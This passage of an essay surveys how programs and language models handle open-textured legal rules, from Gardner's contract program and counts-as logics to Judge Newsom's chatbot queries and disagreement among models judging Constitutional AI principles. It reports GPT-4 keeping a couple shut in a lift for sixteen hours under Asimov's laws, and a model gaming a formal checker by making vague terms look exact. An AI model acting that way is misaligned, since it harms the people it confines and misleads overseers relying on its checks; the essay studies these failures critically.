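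This is useful because a student who noticed only the question about the post would miss that the first telegram may not have been an offer. But Gordon suspects that the program identifies too many issues. It seems to flag any point that matters to the next step, even if that point could not change the final result. For instance, lawyers might argue about the printed clause when there would be no contract whichever of them was right.

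Gardner also settled some questions before the program started. She translated Seller's telegram as presupposing an offer and declaring that Seller accepts it. That reading is natural, but in a less straightforward case, what a message meant could be the hardest question, and the program would receive the answer as a fact.

### Arguing from precedents

Later programs tried to argue about open terms without first labelling them. One of these, Kevin Ashley's HYPO, deals with trade secrets. Ashley described 30 precedents using 13 "dimensions" that matter in such disputes. One dimension is how many people had been told the secret, since the owner's case weakens as that number rises. Given a new dispute, HYPO ranks the precedents by the dimensions they share with it and finds the best ones for each side. It then builds an argument in three steps. One side cites a favourable precedent, the other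 points out how it differs from the dispute and cites a counterexample, and the first side explains why the counterexample is different too. HYPO can also change the facts to show how the argument would change. Greenspun reports that when Ashley tested it on real disputes, it cited many of the same cases as the lawyers and judges had. HYPO suits the penumbra because it presents arguments for each side and doesn't declare a winner, but it can't raise a consideration outside Ashley's 13 dimensions.

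Other researchers combined the two approaches. Governatori, Francesconi and Grabmair describe CABARET, a program by Edwina Rissland and David Skalak that reasons from cases within a framework of rules. Bench-Capon and Visser also discuss a statistical method that a researcher applied to the term "suitable employment" in Dutch unemployment law. It gives each relevant circumstance a weight, and a job counts as suitable if the total passes a threshold. The formula summarises a long line of decisions, so it works best where courts have already decided most of what the term covers.

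### Deadlines and tax sums as a training signal

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose a similar division of work for language models. They distinguish "bound determinations", such as deadlines, tax sums and eligibility rules, from open-textured ones, such as whether conduct was reasonable. In their design, a language model translates the law into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for statutes. A separate checker that does not use a language model accepts or rejects the result.

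One example is the German law on deadlines. A period triggered by an event starts the next day. A one-month period triggered on 31 January ends on the last day of February, and if that is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the deadline moves to the next working day. The checker can prove that, for any date entered, the program never sets a deadline before the triggering event.

For open-textured questions, the checker can check only the structure of an argument. US courts consider five factors when they decide whether an activity affects trade between states enough for Congress to regulate it. The language model has to mark each factor as supporting regulation, opposing it or neutral, and give a reason. The checker confirms that the model has covered all five in the right order. One factor is whether the activity is "economic in nature", and the checker can't determine whether growing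 a plant at home fits that description.

The checker's verdicts would also be used to train the model. A well-formed translation would earn full credit if it passed tests taken from legal commentaries and partial credit if it failed them, while a malformed one would earn nothing. This would allow training on thousands of provisions without a lawyer marking every attempt.

Heydari and Leowald have not benchmarked such a system, and describe their article as a theoretical foundation. They cite other researchers' results as encouragement. GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala with valid syntax 88.8 per cent of the time, and writing the French rules on family benefits in Catala exposed a mistake in the software the government was using. The second result is more impressive, because a program with valid syntax can still misstate the law.

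They acknowledge this problem, which they call the specification gap. It is especially troublesome for open-textured terms, because a model could score well by making a vague term look exact. Suppose it translated "good cause for a late claim" as "the claim was less than thirty days late". The program would be well formed, and it would fail only if the tests included a claim over the limit with a good excuse or one under it with a poor excuse. The proposal includes translating the program back and checking how closely the result matches the original text. This should catch crude substitutions like this one, but subtler ones would be harder to detect.

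### Whether a program can find the line

Gardner's program and the 2026 proposal both need a way to tell which questions are open. Gordon sets out the simplest account, which uses a single consistent set of rules. A case is clear if the rules and the facts together entail that the claim succeeds, or entail that it fails, and hard if they entail neither.

Gordon thought this too simple because lawyers work with several competing interpretations of the law. He proposed that a case is clear if all the known interpretations give the same result, so "clear" means only that nobody has yet produced a respectable argument for the other side. He expected even this test to be extremely slow to run on a computer, and expected that with some kinds of logic the search might never finish. It matters more to a litigant that a later decision can add an interpretation and turn a clear case into a hard one.

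Heydari and Leowald expect the line to move mostly in the other direction, as courts decide doubtful cases and so make later ones clear. In an example they take from the philosopher John Horty, a court bans a moped from a park because its speed endangers pedestrians, although people ride it for fun. That decision ranks danger above recreation, so a later court must also ban a motorised scooter that is just as dangerous. But the ranking doesn't settle whether to admit an ambulance, which introduces a reason the first court never weighed.

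Another of their examples undermines their argument. A federal appeal court had held that a floating construction platform was not a "vessel", and when a dispute arose over a dredge, it treated the question as settled by that precedent. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Stewart v. Dutra Construction Co.* (2005) and held that the dredge was a vessel. A program that followed precedent would have labelled the question easy and given the same wrong answer as the appeal court, and a certificate of correctness might have discouraged the injured party from appealing.

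### How an easy question becomes hard

Gardner later worked on a real dispute between Alaska and the federal government over undersea land that might contain oil. Gardner writes in *Rules and Cases for Legal Reasoning* (1998) that existing programs could account for a "disappointingly small" share of the reasoning.

Part of the dispute was over whether southern Harrison Bay was legally a bay. A treaty requires a bay to be at least as large as a semicircle whose diameter is the line across its mouth. The mouth was about 12 nautical miles wide, so it needed an area of about 57 square nautical miles. This is as easy to check as a German deadline, and both sides agreed that it passed.

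The two sides disagreed about whether passing the semicircle test was enough, because the treaty also requires a "well-marked indentation" with "landlocked" waters. Alaska argued from the treaty's drafting history that any water passing the test automatically met those conditions. The Special Master, whom the Supreme Court had appointed to hear the case, examined the history and rejected that argument. He found it unclear how the other conditions fitted together, so he compared southern Harrison Bay with five earlier bays of similar shape. He could arrange those five on a numerical scale, southern Harrison Bay fell within the landlocked range, and neither side objected.

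A question with a numerical answer can therefore depend on one that is open to argument, and an open-textured word can end up with a numerical test, so a program can't separate clear cases from unclear ones by looking for numbers. It can't always separate them by looking only at the rule being applied, either. The same case involved a pier about a mile long, and under the treaty Alaska's waters extended from the end of the pier. The federal government argued for an exception, relying on a statute about an oil pipeline and regulations on building in navigable waters. The Master's report cited more than forty statutes, and Gardner says nobody could have known in advance which ones a program would need.

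Adding a rule's purpose to the program can also turn an easy case into a hard one. A program with only the wording of Fuller's station rule would label the dozing passenger's case easy and conclude that he should be fined, but it would label the case hard if a programmer added the rule's purpose as a competing reason. A program that stored only the statutes on wills would also have labeled Elmer Palmer's claim in *Riggs v. Palmer* easy.

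The programmer could therefore add the principle that people may not profit from their own wrongs. The program would then flag Elmer's case as hard, but it would also flag the cases of Dworkin's long-term trespassers, although the law plainly lets some of them keep the land. Under Gardner's tests any conflict makes a question hard, so a program with many broad principles would flag almost every question. Leaving out all such principles would let cases like Elmer's pass as clear. To do better, the program would have to weigh how much each principle matters in each case, which is the kind of judgement that separating clear cases from unclear ones was meant to leave to people.

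Classifying a hard question as easy is the more serious mistake, because nobody may notice that there was anything to argue about. Classifying an easy question as hard wastes some of a lawyer's time. Designers should therefore accept a good many mistakes of the second kind, even though this means automating less.

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) recommends starting with simple cases and extending automation as methods improve. That seems sensible if people can challenge the classification of a case as simple, as well as the result. The paper's examples show why they would need to. A consumer protection act may displace the general law of sale, but only if the buyer counts as a consumer, so a court can apply a statute correctly and still have chosen the wrong one. Even a correctly calculated deadline may not decide a case, as when the Vermont court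 made an exception for Senator Hunter's late petition.

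## Rules for software agents: what counts as a vehicle or as personal data

Gardner's program could leave a hard question to a judge, and the delay did no harm. A software agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, may have nobody to ask. If it requests a patient's blood type from a hospital's records system late at night, the system has to release the information or refuse. A multi-agent system consists of several agents acting in a shared environment, often under common rules. Its designers want rules that last for years without amendment, so they write them in general words, but an agent needs a definite answer every time it acts. Human institutions have the same difficulty, but they employ officials to deal with it case by case.

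### Abstract rules and concrete actions

Grossi and Dignum, in *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions*, observe that vaguer rules are easier to keep stable but less well defined. One of their examples is a ban on age discrimination in an electronic institution, such as an online auction. A programmer can't enforce the ban by blocking a "discriminate" action, because the agents are very unlikely to have an action by that name. Agents send messages, read records and make payments, and somebody has to decide which of these amount to discrimination.

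Such a decision takes the form "X counts as Y in context C", a formula that the American philosopher John Searle used to explain how institutions create facts. Cars have wheels whatever anyone decides, but they are vehicles in a technical legal sense only because a legal system treats them as such. A counts-as rule sorts things into categories, and other rules attach permissions, duties or penalties to those categories.

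Spanish law requires a living organ donor to consent, and in Grossi and Dignum's example, signing form 32 counts as consenting. They doubt that anyone would accept wearing a red hat as consent, and ask why one translation of "consent" is acceptable and the other is not.

Counts-as rules can easily cover cases they shouldn't. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that follow norms, gives the example of a rule that leaving a shop with an item without paying for it counts as stealing. An agent that applied this rule literally would accuse a customer of theft if her card payment had failed without her noticing.

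### Turning a ban on discrimination into messages

Grossi, Dignum and Meyer (2007), in *A Formal Road from Institutional Norms to Organizational Structures*, translate a similar ban step by step. It forbids a set of public web services to discriminate by citizenship. The designer first describes the effect of discrimination, which is that Dutch applicants are always accepted and others never are. She then adds that sending message 33 counts as accepting an applicant and sending message 38 counts as rejecting one. Her last rule is that accepting applicants if they are Dutch and rejecting them otherwise counts as discriminating. A service therefore discriminates if its procedure is to send message 33 to Dutch applicants and message 38 to everyone else.

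Suppose the designer had written instead that paying ten euros counts as discriminating. Whatever is true of discriminating would then be true of paying, so a Dutch applicant who paid would always get in and a Belgian who paid never would. The logic allows this rule, but the consequence derived from it is absurd enough for her to notice her mistake.

Her description of discrimination can also be too narrow. Suppose a service accepts everybody but charges foreigners double. Most people would call this discrimination by citizenship, but her description excludes it because it requires that a foreigner be left without access. She was thinking about refusals, much as the makers of Hart's park rule were thinking about cars. Because her description is written in formulas, she can see exactly which line she needs to change.

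### Two towns and a bicycle

In the mid-2000s Davide Grossi, John-Jules Meyer and Frank Dignum, then at Utrecht University, applied this approach to Hart's rule against vehicles in the park. They quoted his question whether bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are vehicles under the rule, and restated the penumbra as a question of what counts as what.

In their example, two towns, here called Ashby and Barton, apply the same ban on vehicles in public parks. Both count cars as vehicles, but only Ashby counts bicycles. A cyclist therefore breaks the rule in Ashby's park but not in Barton's.

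To express this in logic, we use interpretations, each of which assigns to every word the set of things it applies to. An interpretation satisfies "a bicycle is a kind of vehicle" if every bicycle is in its set of vehicles. A context is the set of all interpretations that an institution's definitions allow.

In a world with only one car, one bicycle and one skateboard, and no dispute about which is which, only the word "vehicle" is open to interpretation. It could apply to any of eight sets, from none of the three things to all of them. Ashby's definitions allow either the car and the bicycle or all three things. Barton's allow either the car alone or the car and the skateboard.

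Each town has two permitted interpretations because neither has decided whether a skateboard is a vehicle. In Ashby, a skateboard is a vehicle under one interpretation but not the other, so the town's definitions don't determine whether it is one. This models Hart's distinction well. The core contains whatever is a vehicle under every permitted interpretation, and the penumbra contains whatever is a vehicle under only some of them. Unlike the British nationality program, the logic can therefore represent a question as open.

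We can also pool the two towns' interpretations into a wider context of four. Cars are vehicles in all four, but bicycles are vehicles in only two. A driver who knows she is in one of the towns, but not which, can be sure the ban covers her car.

### Truth in a context

The usual notation for "A counts as B in context c" is [c](A → B). The arrow means that whatever is A is also B, and [c] means that this holds in every interpretation belonging to c. So [Ashby](bicycle → vehicle) is true and [Barton](bicycle → vehicle) is false. Barton has decided that bicycles are not vehicles, so [Barton](bicycle → not vehicle) is true.

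In ordinary reasoning about necessity, whatever is necessarily true is true, but a statement that holds in a context may be false under an interpretation outside that context. For example, the interpretation in which the car is the only vehicle belongs to Barton's context but not to Ashby's. Under this interpretation, a bicycle is not a vehicle, but bicycles still count as vehicles in Ashby, since that depends only on Ashby's own interpretations. In Grossi and Dignum's system, too, what holds in one context stays the same whichever context we consider it from. A clerk in Barton can therefore work out what Ashby's law requires without accepting Ashby's definition.

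Within a single context, the reasoning is ordinary deduction, which doesn't allow for unstated exceptions. If trucks count as vehicles in Ashby, so do trucks on pedestals, and Fuller's war memorial is a vehicle unless the town has written an exception. Likewise, if signing form 32 counts as consenting, so does signing it under threat. Grossi and Dignum noticed this problem with threats, and in their system counts-as rules are defaults, which apply unless a higher-priority rule overrides them. This handles exceptions more naturally, but somebody still has to write the rule about threats.

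### Rules a town makes and classifications that follow

Suppose Ashby's council enacts a by-law that any conveyance for people or goods counts as a vehicle. Everyone already accepts that bicycles are conveyances for people, so bicycles count as vehicles in Ashby even though the by-law doesn't mention them. Grossi, Meyer and Dignum use an example like this to distinguish the rules an institution lays down, which they call constitutive, from classifications that follow from those rules.

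The formula [c](A → B) can't by itself distinguish the rules the council enacted from other statements that hold in Ashby. "Conveyances are vehicles" and "bicycles are vehicles" both hold in every interpretation that Ashby allows, so we also need a list of the enacted rules. "Bicycles are conveyances" holds in Ashby too, but it shouldn't be attributed to the town because it holds everywhere else.

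This matters when somebody wants to change the law. The council has no rule about bicycles to repeal, so if cyclists complain, it has to narrow the by-law on conveyances or add an exception. Under the same by-law, pushchairs and shopping trolleys are also vehicles, which the councillors may not have noticed. A program can list such consequences before they vote, which seems to me one of the method's more useful applications.

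### Blood type and race in four institutions

Grossi, Aldewereld and colleagues apply the approach to personal data in *Ontological Aspects in the Implementation of Norms in Agent-Based Electronic Institutions*. They imagine an agent that visits every organisation holding information about its owner, checks that each one stores only what the law allows, and asks for corrections or deletions. The agent must handle rules that differ from place to place, and the table gives the paper's account of how four of them treat blood type and race.

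| Context | Blood type | Race |
|---|---|---|
| EU law in general | Forbidden without special authorisation | Forbidden without special authorisation |
| Dutch police | Permitted if relevant to a criminal or suspect | Permitted if relevant, as part of a physical description |
| Hospitals | Usually permitted | Permitted only for illnesses closely related to race |
| Spain's transplant organisation | Permitted | Never permitted in allocating organs |

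They then write formulas for the Dutch police and the Spanish transplant organisation. Both inherit a general rule that relevant personal data are allowed, and both treat blood type and "anthropometric properties" (physical characteristics such as size and weight) as relevant. They disagree only about whether race is an anthropometric property. The police say it is, which makes data about race allowed, while the transplant organisation says it isn't. A further clause states that data about race are either anthropometric or irrelevant, so they can't be made relevant by classifying race as a blood type.

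The formulas neatly show how one disagreement about classification leads to opposite results under the same general rule, but they give a strange account of why the transplant organisation may not use race. Spanish law forbids it, whether or not race is a physical characteristic, because organs must go to patients fairly, on clinical and geographical grounds. The formulas turn this decision about fairness into a definition, which Schauer criticised judges for doing.

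The formulas also fail to produce the prohibition, because they state that relevant data are allowed but not that *only* relevant data are. So even if race is irrelevant to the transplant organisation, the formulas don't determine whether the organisation may store data about race. They also class a record that gives both a patient's weight and race as relevant, and therefore allowed, because weight is an anthropometric property. Both mistakes are easy to correct, and a designer could find them by testing the formulas on a few sample records, but they show that a logical version of a rule may not express the rule correctly.

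### Checking the example against the law

The example also misstates the legal definition. Grossi and colleagues present personal data under EU law as data that both identify a person and reveal such things as racial origin, political opinions or health. The Directive then in force, 95/46/EC, defined personal data much more broadly, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (quoted by the Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection).

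Race and health fall under a separate rule for especially sensitive data. Article 8 of the Directive (European Union, 1995) required member states to prohibit, subject to exceptions, the processing of personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin or concern health. An agent that relied on the narrower definition would not recognise its owner's address or shopping history as personal data, and so would overlook most of the data a shop holds about her.

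The exceptions are also narrower than the example suggests. The medical exception applies only if the person handling the data has a duty of professional secrecy, so it depends on who reads the record as well as where it is kept. For the police, Grossi and colleagues cite a provision about data on offences and convictions, but it doesn't authorise anyone to record a suspect's race or blood type, so the police need permission from another rule. Article 8 does let member states create further exemptions for reasons of substantial public interest.

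The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive in 2018. Advisera's *EU GDPR Chapter 1 Article 4* shows that it kept the broad definition. It also still treats race and health as special categories, which, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9*, now also include genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. The table's main point still holds after these corrections, since institutions may still store different things for different purposes. But they differ much more in what they are allowed to do with personal data than in what they count as personal data.

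### The same comments in two offices

Grossi and colleagues also suggest that information could be personal data in a hospital but not in a police register. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has since considered whether the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. Its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the case.

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, put the Spanish bank Banco Popular into resolution, an alternative to winding it up. The Board later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning nobody could link them to the commenters without additional information. Some commenters complained that the Board had not told them Deloitte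 would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled the Supervisor's decision.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back. It held that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation may prevent anyone but the organisation that collected the data from identifying the people concerned. The case arose under a regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's, according to *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts.

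In this ruling, the same definition of personal data applied to the Board and Deloitte, whereas Ashby and Barton adopted different definitions. The results could differ because the Board might be able to identify an author when Deloitte could not. It would therefore be more accurate for a designer to treat "personal" as a relation between data and whoever holds them than to record a separate context for each organisation. "Legible" works the same way, since it depends on the reader's eyesight as well as the page.

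The two courts also disagreed about whose point of view matters for the duty to inform people. The General Court thought the Supervisor should have examined whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view. The Court of Justice held that only the Board's point of view mattered, even if Deloitte could never have identified anyone, because the Board owed its duty to the commenters when it collected their comments. A program with a perfect record of what counts as personal data for each organisation could therefore still go wrong by consulting the record for Deloitte. Somebody has to specify which organisation's point of view governs each duty.

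### What contexts leave undecided

Contexts work best for recording decisions that people have already made. An agent can receive an electronic institution's definitions and rules when it enters, so it doesn't need a model of every legal system it might visit. Ashby and Barton can define "vehicle" differently without either town misusing the word, and an agent that moves from one to the other can replace the definition and keep the rest of its reasoning.

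When definitions conflict inside a single institution, people have to resolve the conflict. Grossi and colleagues mention Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several countries whose legal terms may differ. They expect its designers to agree on one precise meaning for each disputed term before the system starts running. Hart called this settling questions in advance and in the dark, and it will be a problem if the designers have overlooked something.

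Grossi and colleagues go further and argue that the terms in such rules are vague because their meaning depends on context. This confuses uncertainty about which meaning applies with uncertainty about borderline cases under that meaning. Once we know that we are in Barton, we know that bicycles may enter the park, but Barton will still have borderline cases, such as a bicycle with a small electric motor.

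The logic can't represent things outside its vocabulary. In Grossi and colleagues' system, a classification holds in a context only if that context has words for both categories. Suppose Ashby's vocabulary covers cars, bicycles and skateboards, and a grocery delivery robot arrives at the park gate. Ashby's definitions represent the skateboard's status as undecided, but they don't represent the robot's status at all. The robot is much closer to the unforeseen case that Waismann had in mind.

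A broad rule can sometimes help. Ashby's by-law about conveyances, for example, would cover the robot once someone classified it as a conveyance for goods, but the logic can't make that classification. In practice, the software that reads the gate's sensors will probably assign the robot to whichever existing category fits best, and the system will then give a definite answer. The park authority may never learn that the robot was a new kind of case.

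### Agents that read rules in ordinary language

Most of this work assumed that a person would write every rule in logic. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents language models as a way to avoid that labour, since they can work from a rule in plain English and a picture of the scene. However, as *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) explains, the older method let designers prove that if all the agents followed the rules, the system would never reach certain bad states, such as gridlock.

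A language model can also classify the delivery robot, because its vocabulary isn't limited to the terms that Ashby defined. But this ability doesn't give an agent the authority to decide whether the robot is a vehicle, and two agents might decide differently at the same gate. A language model may therefore not fully solve the problem that the logic of contexts could not solve.

De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, in *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, report on a summer 2025 seminar about such questions at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. One working group imagined two researchers travelling to a seminar there. Pınar works at Utrecht University, which requires staff to take the train to cities under 700 kilometres away. Jaime works at the University of São Paulo, which requires economy flights. They plan to meet on Sunday evening and share a taxi from the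 station, but Pınar's train is running late and the taxi firm closes at 20:00.

The group wanted an agent that could consider whether to break a rule to let the meeting go ahead. In their example, it decides against a flight because flying would violate Utrecht's rule, be uncomfortable and be a poor use of public money. A language model generates the last two reasons on the spot, as they are not among the agent's stored rules. The agent then judges that the later taxi ride would fall only slightly outside the firm's opening hours, and persuades the firm to accept it.

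The taxi is the easier case. The agent doesn't have to interpret "20:00", and it doesn't override the firm's rule, because it asks the firm for an exception and the firm can refuse. The flight is more troubling. Saving public money is also the aim of São Paulo's rule about economy tickets, which doesn't bind a researcher from Utrecht. A language model can easily mix reasons from different institutions in this way, and a record of which rule belongs to which context would help expose such mixing. Pınar should at least be able to see which reasons came from her university and which the agent made up.

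Even Utrecht's numerical rule has a penumbra, because it applies to trips to "cities" and the seminar takes place in a castle in the countryside. An agent that wanted to book a flight could argue that the rule doesn't apply. The university's concern about sustainability counts strongly against that reading, so an agent that considers the rule's purpose as well as its text would probably reject it.

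### Who translates the rule

The Dagstuhl participants disagreed about whether agents should receive rules in ordinary language. Antoine Zimmermann wanted websites to give agents formal rules, because language models can misinterpret a text, approximate it or invent things. Julian Padget and Harko Verhagen had favored formal norms for years, but concluded that they are precise yet brittle, and hard to write and maintain. They now want designers to work from people's values as well, which could guide changes to the norms. This helps only as far as those values are settled, and Hart's toy car example shows that they may not be.

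A working group on policy languages pointed out that any formal version of a legal requirement is an interpretation of it, and that different translators may produce different versions. One of the group's examples limits the use of digital content to ten hours. A general rule language has a term for metered time, but a company's database may record only "total usage time". Someone has to decide whether these are the same, and therefore whether an hour when a film was paused counts toward the limit.

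The group suggested that a legislature might publish the formal version as an annex to the law, so that passing the automatic check would officially count as compliance. This would settle who translates the law into formal rules, and a company could know in advance whether it complied. But the legislature would have to decide what happens when a company passes the check and plainly violates the text, or the reverse. If the check always prevails, companies will aim to pass it rather than to follow the text. Another Dagstuhl group compared such technical measures to smoke detectors, which lead some people to stop smoking indoors and others to take out the batteries.

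Some newer systems use counts-as rules for narrower tasks. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) describes agents that share a store of knowledge, where a passage counts as validated once it passes review. A separate rule restricts which agents receive notifications about it. This works because the reviewer's approval gives the passage its status, so nobody needs to interpret "validated" again. The passage may still be false, just as Hart's official scorer can settle the score and get it wrong.

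### Learning what a community enforces

Researchers also know less about how the new agents handle rules. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that earlier work on norms in multi-agent systems assumes a mechanism that the experimenter designed and built into the agents. We can read the formula that makes a bicycle a vehicle in Ashby's definitions, but we may not know what mechanism produced a language model's classification. Researchers then have to study the agent's behaviour, much as biologists study animals.

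*Reading the Room* (2026) tested whether such agents can learn a community's rules from interaction alone. The experimenters invented norms that determined whether an agent could take part in a debate, so that agents couldn't rely on norms from their training. The basic agents failed to learn the norms, even though doing so would have made their answers more accurate. When other members of the community also had irrelevant habits, the agents copied these along with the enforced norm, even when the experimenters penalised needless imitation. In the position of Hart's boy at the church door, these agents would have copied which hand the father used as well as taking off their hats.

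## Language models reading rules: an insurance clause and written rules for AI

Language models learn from a lot of everyday writing, so a judge might consult one to learn what people ordinarily mean by a word. Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, tried this in a dispute over whether a man who installed a trampoline was "landscaping". Companies that write rules for their own models have a related problem, because the model has to determine what the words cover.

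### A trampoline in Alabama

James Snell ran a landscaping business in Fairhope, Alabama. A family hired him to prune trees, lay turf, install sprinklers and set a trampoline level with the ground. He dug a pit, drained it, built retaining walls of concrete blocks and capped them with wood. Then he assembled the trampoline and lowered it in. A few years later a girl fell off it and hit her face on the wood. Her father sued the family and later added Snell to the case.

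Snell's insurance covered injuries only if they arose from his "landscaping", a word the policy did not define. He sued the insurer when it refused to defend him. The trial court held that installing a trampoline was not landscaping in the everyday sense. Branch (2024), in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, upheld that result on appeal without deciding what the word meant. On his application, Snell had ticked "No" when asked whether he built or erected recreational or playground equipment. Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so he would have lost even if the court had read "landscaping" in his favour.

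### What Newsom asked the chatbots

Newsom joined Branch's opinion in full, but wrote separately about the hours he had spent trying to define "landscaping" before he saw that the application form would settle the case. Dictionaries had not helped much. A definition that requires plants or other natural features excludes garden paths and lights, and one that requires improving how a place looks excludes regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. Newsom had once regraded his own yard for a practical reason and thought of it as landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why.

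One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It defined the word as changing the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and gave paths and fences as examples. Newsom thought this matched how people talk. When they asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard answered that there was "no right or wrong answer". It said the installation was landscaping if the word covers any change to the visible features of land, but not if it covers only planting and looking after vegetation.

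Bard's reply seems more useful because it identified the choice a court would have had to make. Newsom put Bard's reply in an appendix and summarised both replies as suggesting that Snell's work might be landscaping, but neither affected the outcome.

He later decided that asking about the trampoline had been a mistake. He thought a model could help a judge as a dictionary does, by describing how people use a word, but should not apply the word to the facts of a case. This approach is more cautious, but it brings back the problem Tobia found with dictionaries, that their definitions are too broad. ChatGPT's definition of landscaping, for example, covers building a garage if taken literally.

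### Arguments for and against asking a model

Newsom's main argument was that models learn from ordinary language, which is the language judges want to understand. Their training text ranges from novels to comment threads, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind an early version of ChatGPT, learned from more than 400 billion words. Models can also use context to distinguish a baseball bat from the animal. Asking one costs far less than surveying the public, and a judge can publish the exact questions and answers, whereas judges who quote a dictionary seldom explain why they chose one definition over another.

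Newsom also considered the objections that models sometimes invent facts, that people who write little online have less influence on a model's answers, and that a lawyer could try different models, or reword a question, until she got the answer she wanted. He replied that lawyers already slant facts and look for definitions that suit them, and that dictionaries also rely on published writing. These replies suggest that models may be no worse than the sources judges use now, but they don't show that a model's answer is accurate.

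In one of his own tests, ChatGPT defined "toboggan" only as a sled, although in parts of the American South the word can also mean a knitted hat. A judge in Alabama who relied on that answer could misread an order for a hundred toboggans.

The argument from training text is also incomplete. After a chatbot has learned to predict text, companies train it further, which can push it towards a single confident answer. Its replies therefore do not simply reflect how people write. Publishing the question also does not always make the test repeatable. For example, Google had already replaced Bard when the court issued its opinion.

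Newsom recommended trying several wordings and models, and asking each question many times to see how often the answer changes. Varying the wording matters because a different prompt can reverse the answer, as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) reports for the trampoline question.

### One answer where people would see a dispute

Gur-Arieh and her co-authors use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate readings and a model returns only one, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle the meaning. They include vague terms as well as ambiguous ones. A model often has to pick a meaning to be useful, so they object only when the choice does harm, for example by hiding a value judgement or making a borderline case look clear.

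In 2023 a school district in Iowa had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". It used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book. The Bible is a borderline case because it contains passages that refer to sex. A yes or no from ChatGPT doesn't tell the librarian the case is doubtful, so she may never ask a colleague about it.

People and institutions also settle on one reading of a rule all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a language model differs because so many people consult it, they tend to treat its polished answer as final, and nobody can appeal against it. A court that decided what "landscaping" means would have to give reasons, which a higher court could reject.

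The paper uses *Snell* as an example, but the case fits only in part. ChatGPT answered "yes" without mentioning the other reading, but Bard set out both and declined to choose. Newsom wanted models to report how confident they were, and Branch decided the case on another ground. Models can evidently show users that a question is open, and the paper recommends training them to do this more often or to ask what the user means.

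### Five models and the same rule

Developers also use models to apply rules to other models' answers. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. A model then chooses which of two answers fits a principle better, and the developers train on those choices. How the model reads a principle during training therefore affects how the finished system behaves.

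In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) illustrate the danger with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. They asked GPT-4 to follow these laws while operating an imaginary lift during a deadly epidemic. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside. After sixteen hours, with one passenger crying, it still refused to let them out, though it proposed contacting the building's managers. It had recognised that imprisonment might also be a harm but judged infection to be worse, although Asimov's laws don't rank the two.

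For their main experiments, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. They gave five openly available models real conversations between people and a chatbot, and asked each model whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule. They measured disagreement among the models by entropy, which is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) when a share *p* of the models answer yes. The entropy is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

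For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. Under one rule, which required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models failed to agree in 86 per cent of conversations.

Some of this disagreement may be about whether the rule requires anything of a particular response, rather than about what benefits humanity. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a soup recipe and gets one. A strict judge could say the recipe breaks the rule because it doesn't mention humanity, while a lenient judge could say it complies because nothing in it is selfish. He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether a rule applies to the situation.

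The five models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, are much weaker than the best current ones, so these rates may be out of date. More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Eleanor Clifford and colleagues in which different interpreters of the same written principles agreed only 73 per cent of the time.

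### Telling models how to read

One remedy He and colleagues tested was to leave the rule unchanged and tell the models how to interpret it. They adapted twelve instructions from the guides that American judges use. One is to follow the ordinary meaning of the words and not guess at their purpose. Another is to serve the purpose, even if that means departing from the text. A third is to treat anything the rule doesn't address as outside it.

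Without instruction, all five models leaned on average towards the purpose-based reading in conversations where purpose and text led to different verdicts. In the Brazilian experiments, by contrast, text had the stronger influence on human readers. The models' leanings also varied by rule, and most leaned towards the narrower, text-based reading of a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity.

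The researchers tried the instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Most instructions reduced disagreement, but none worked best for every rule. For the rule about humanity's benefit, average disagreement fell from 0.76 to 0.57 when the models were told to give every word some effect. For a rule that a reply must show flexibility and "clearly prefer human control", it fell from 0.64 to 0.43 when they were told to treat any list in the rule as complete, but rose slightly, to 0.66, when they were told to follow the rule's purpose.

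An instruction can make models more consistent, but consistency doesn't show which instruction a developer should choose, because models can agree completely on either of two opposite answers. If every model followed the text of Fuller's station rule, they would all find that the dozing passenger broke it, but if they all followed its purpose, they might all find that he didn't.

### Rewriting the rule

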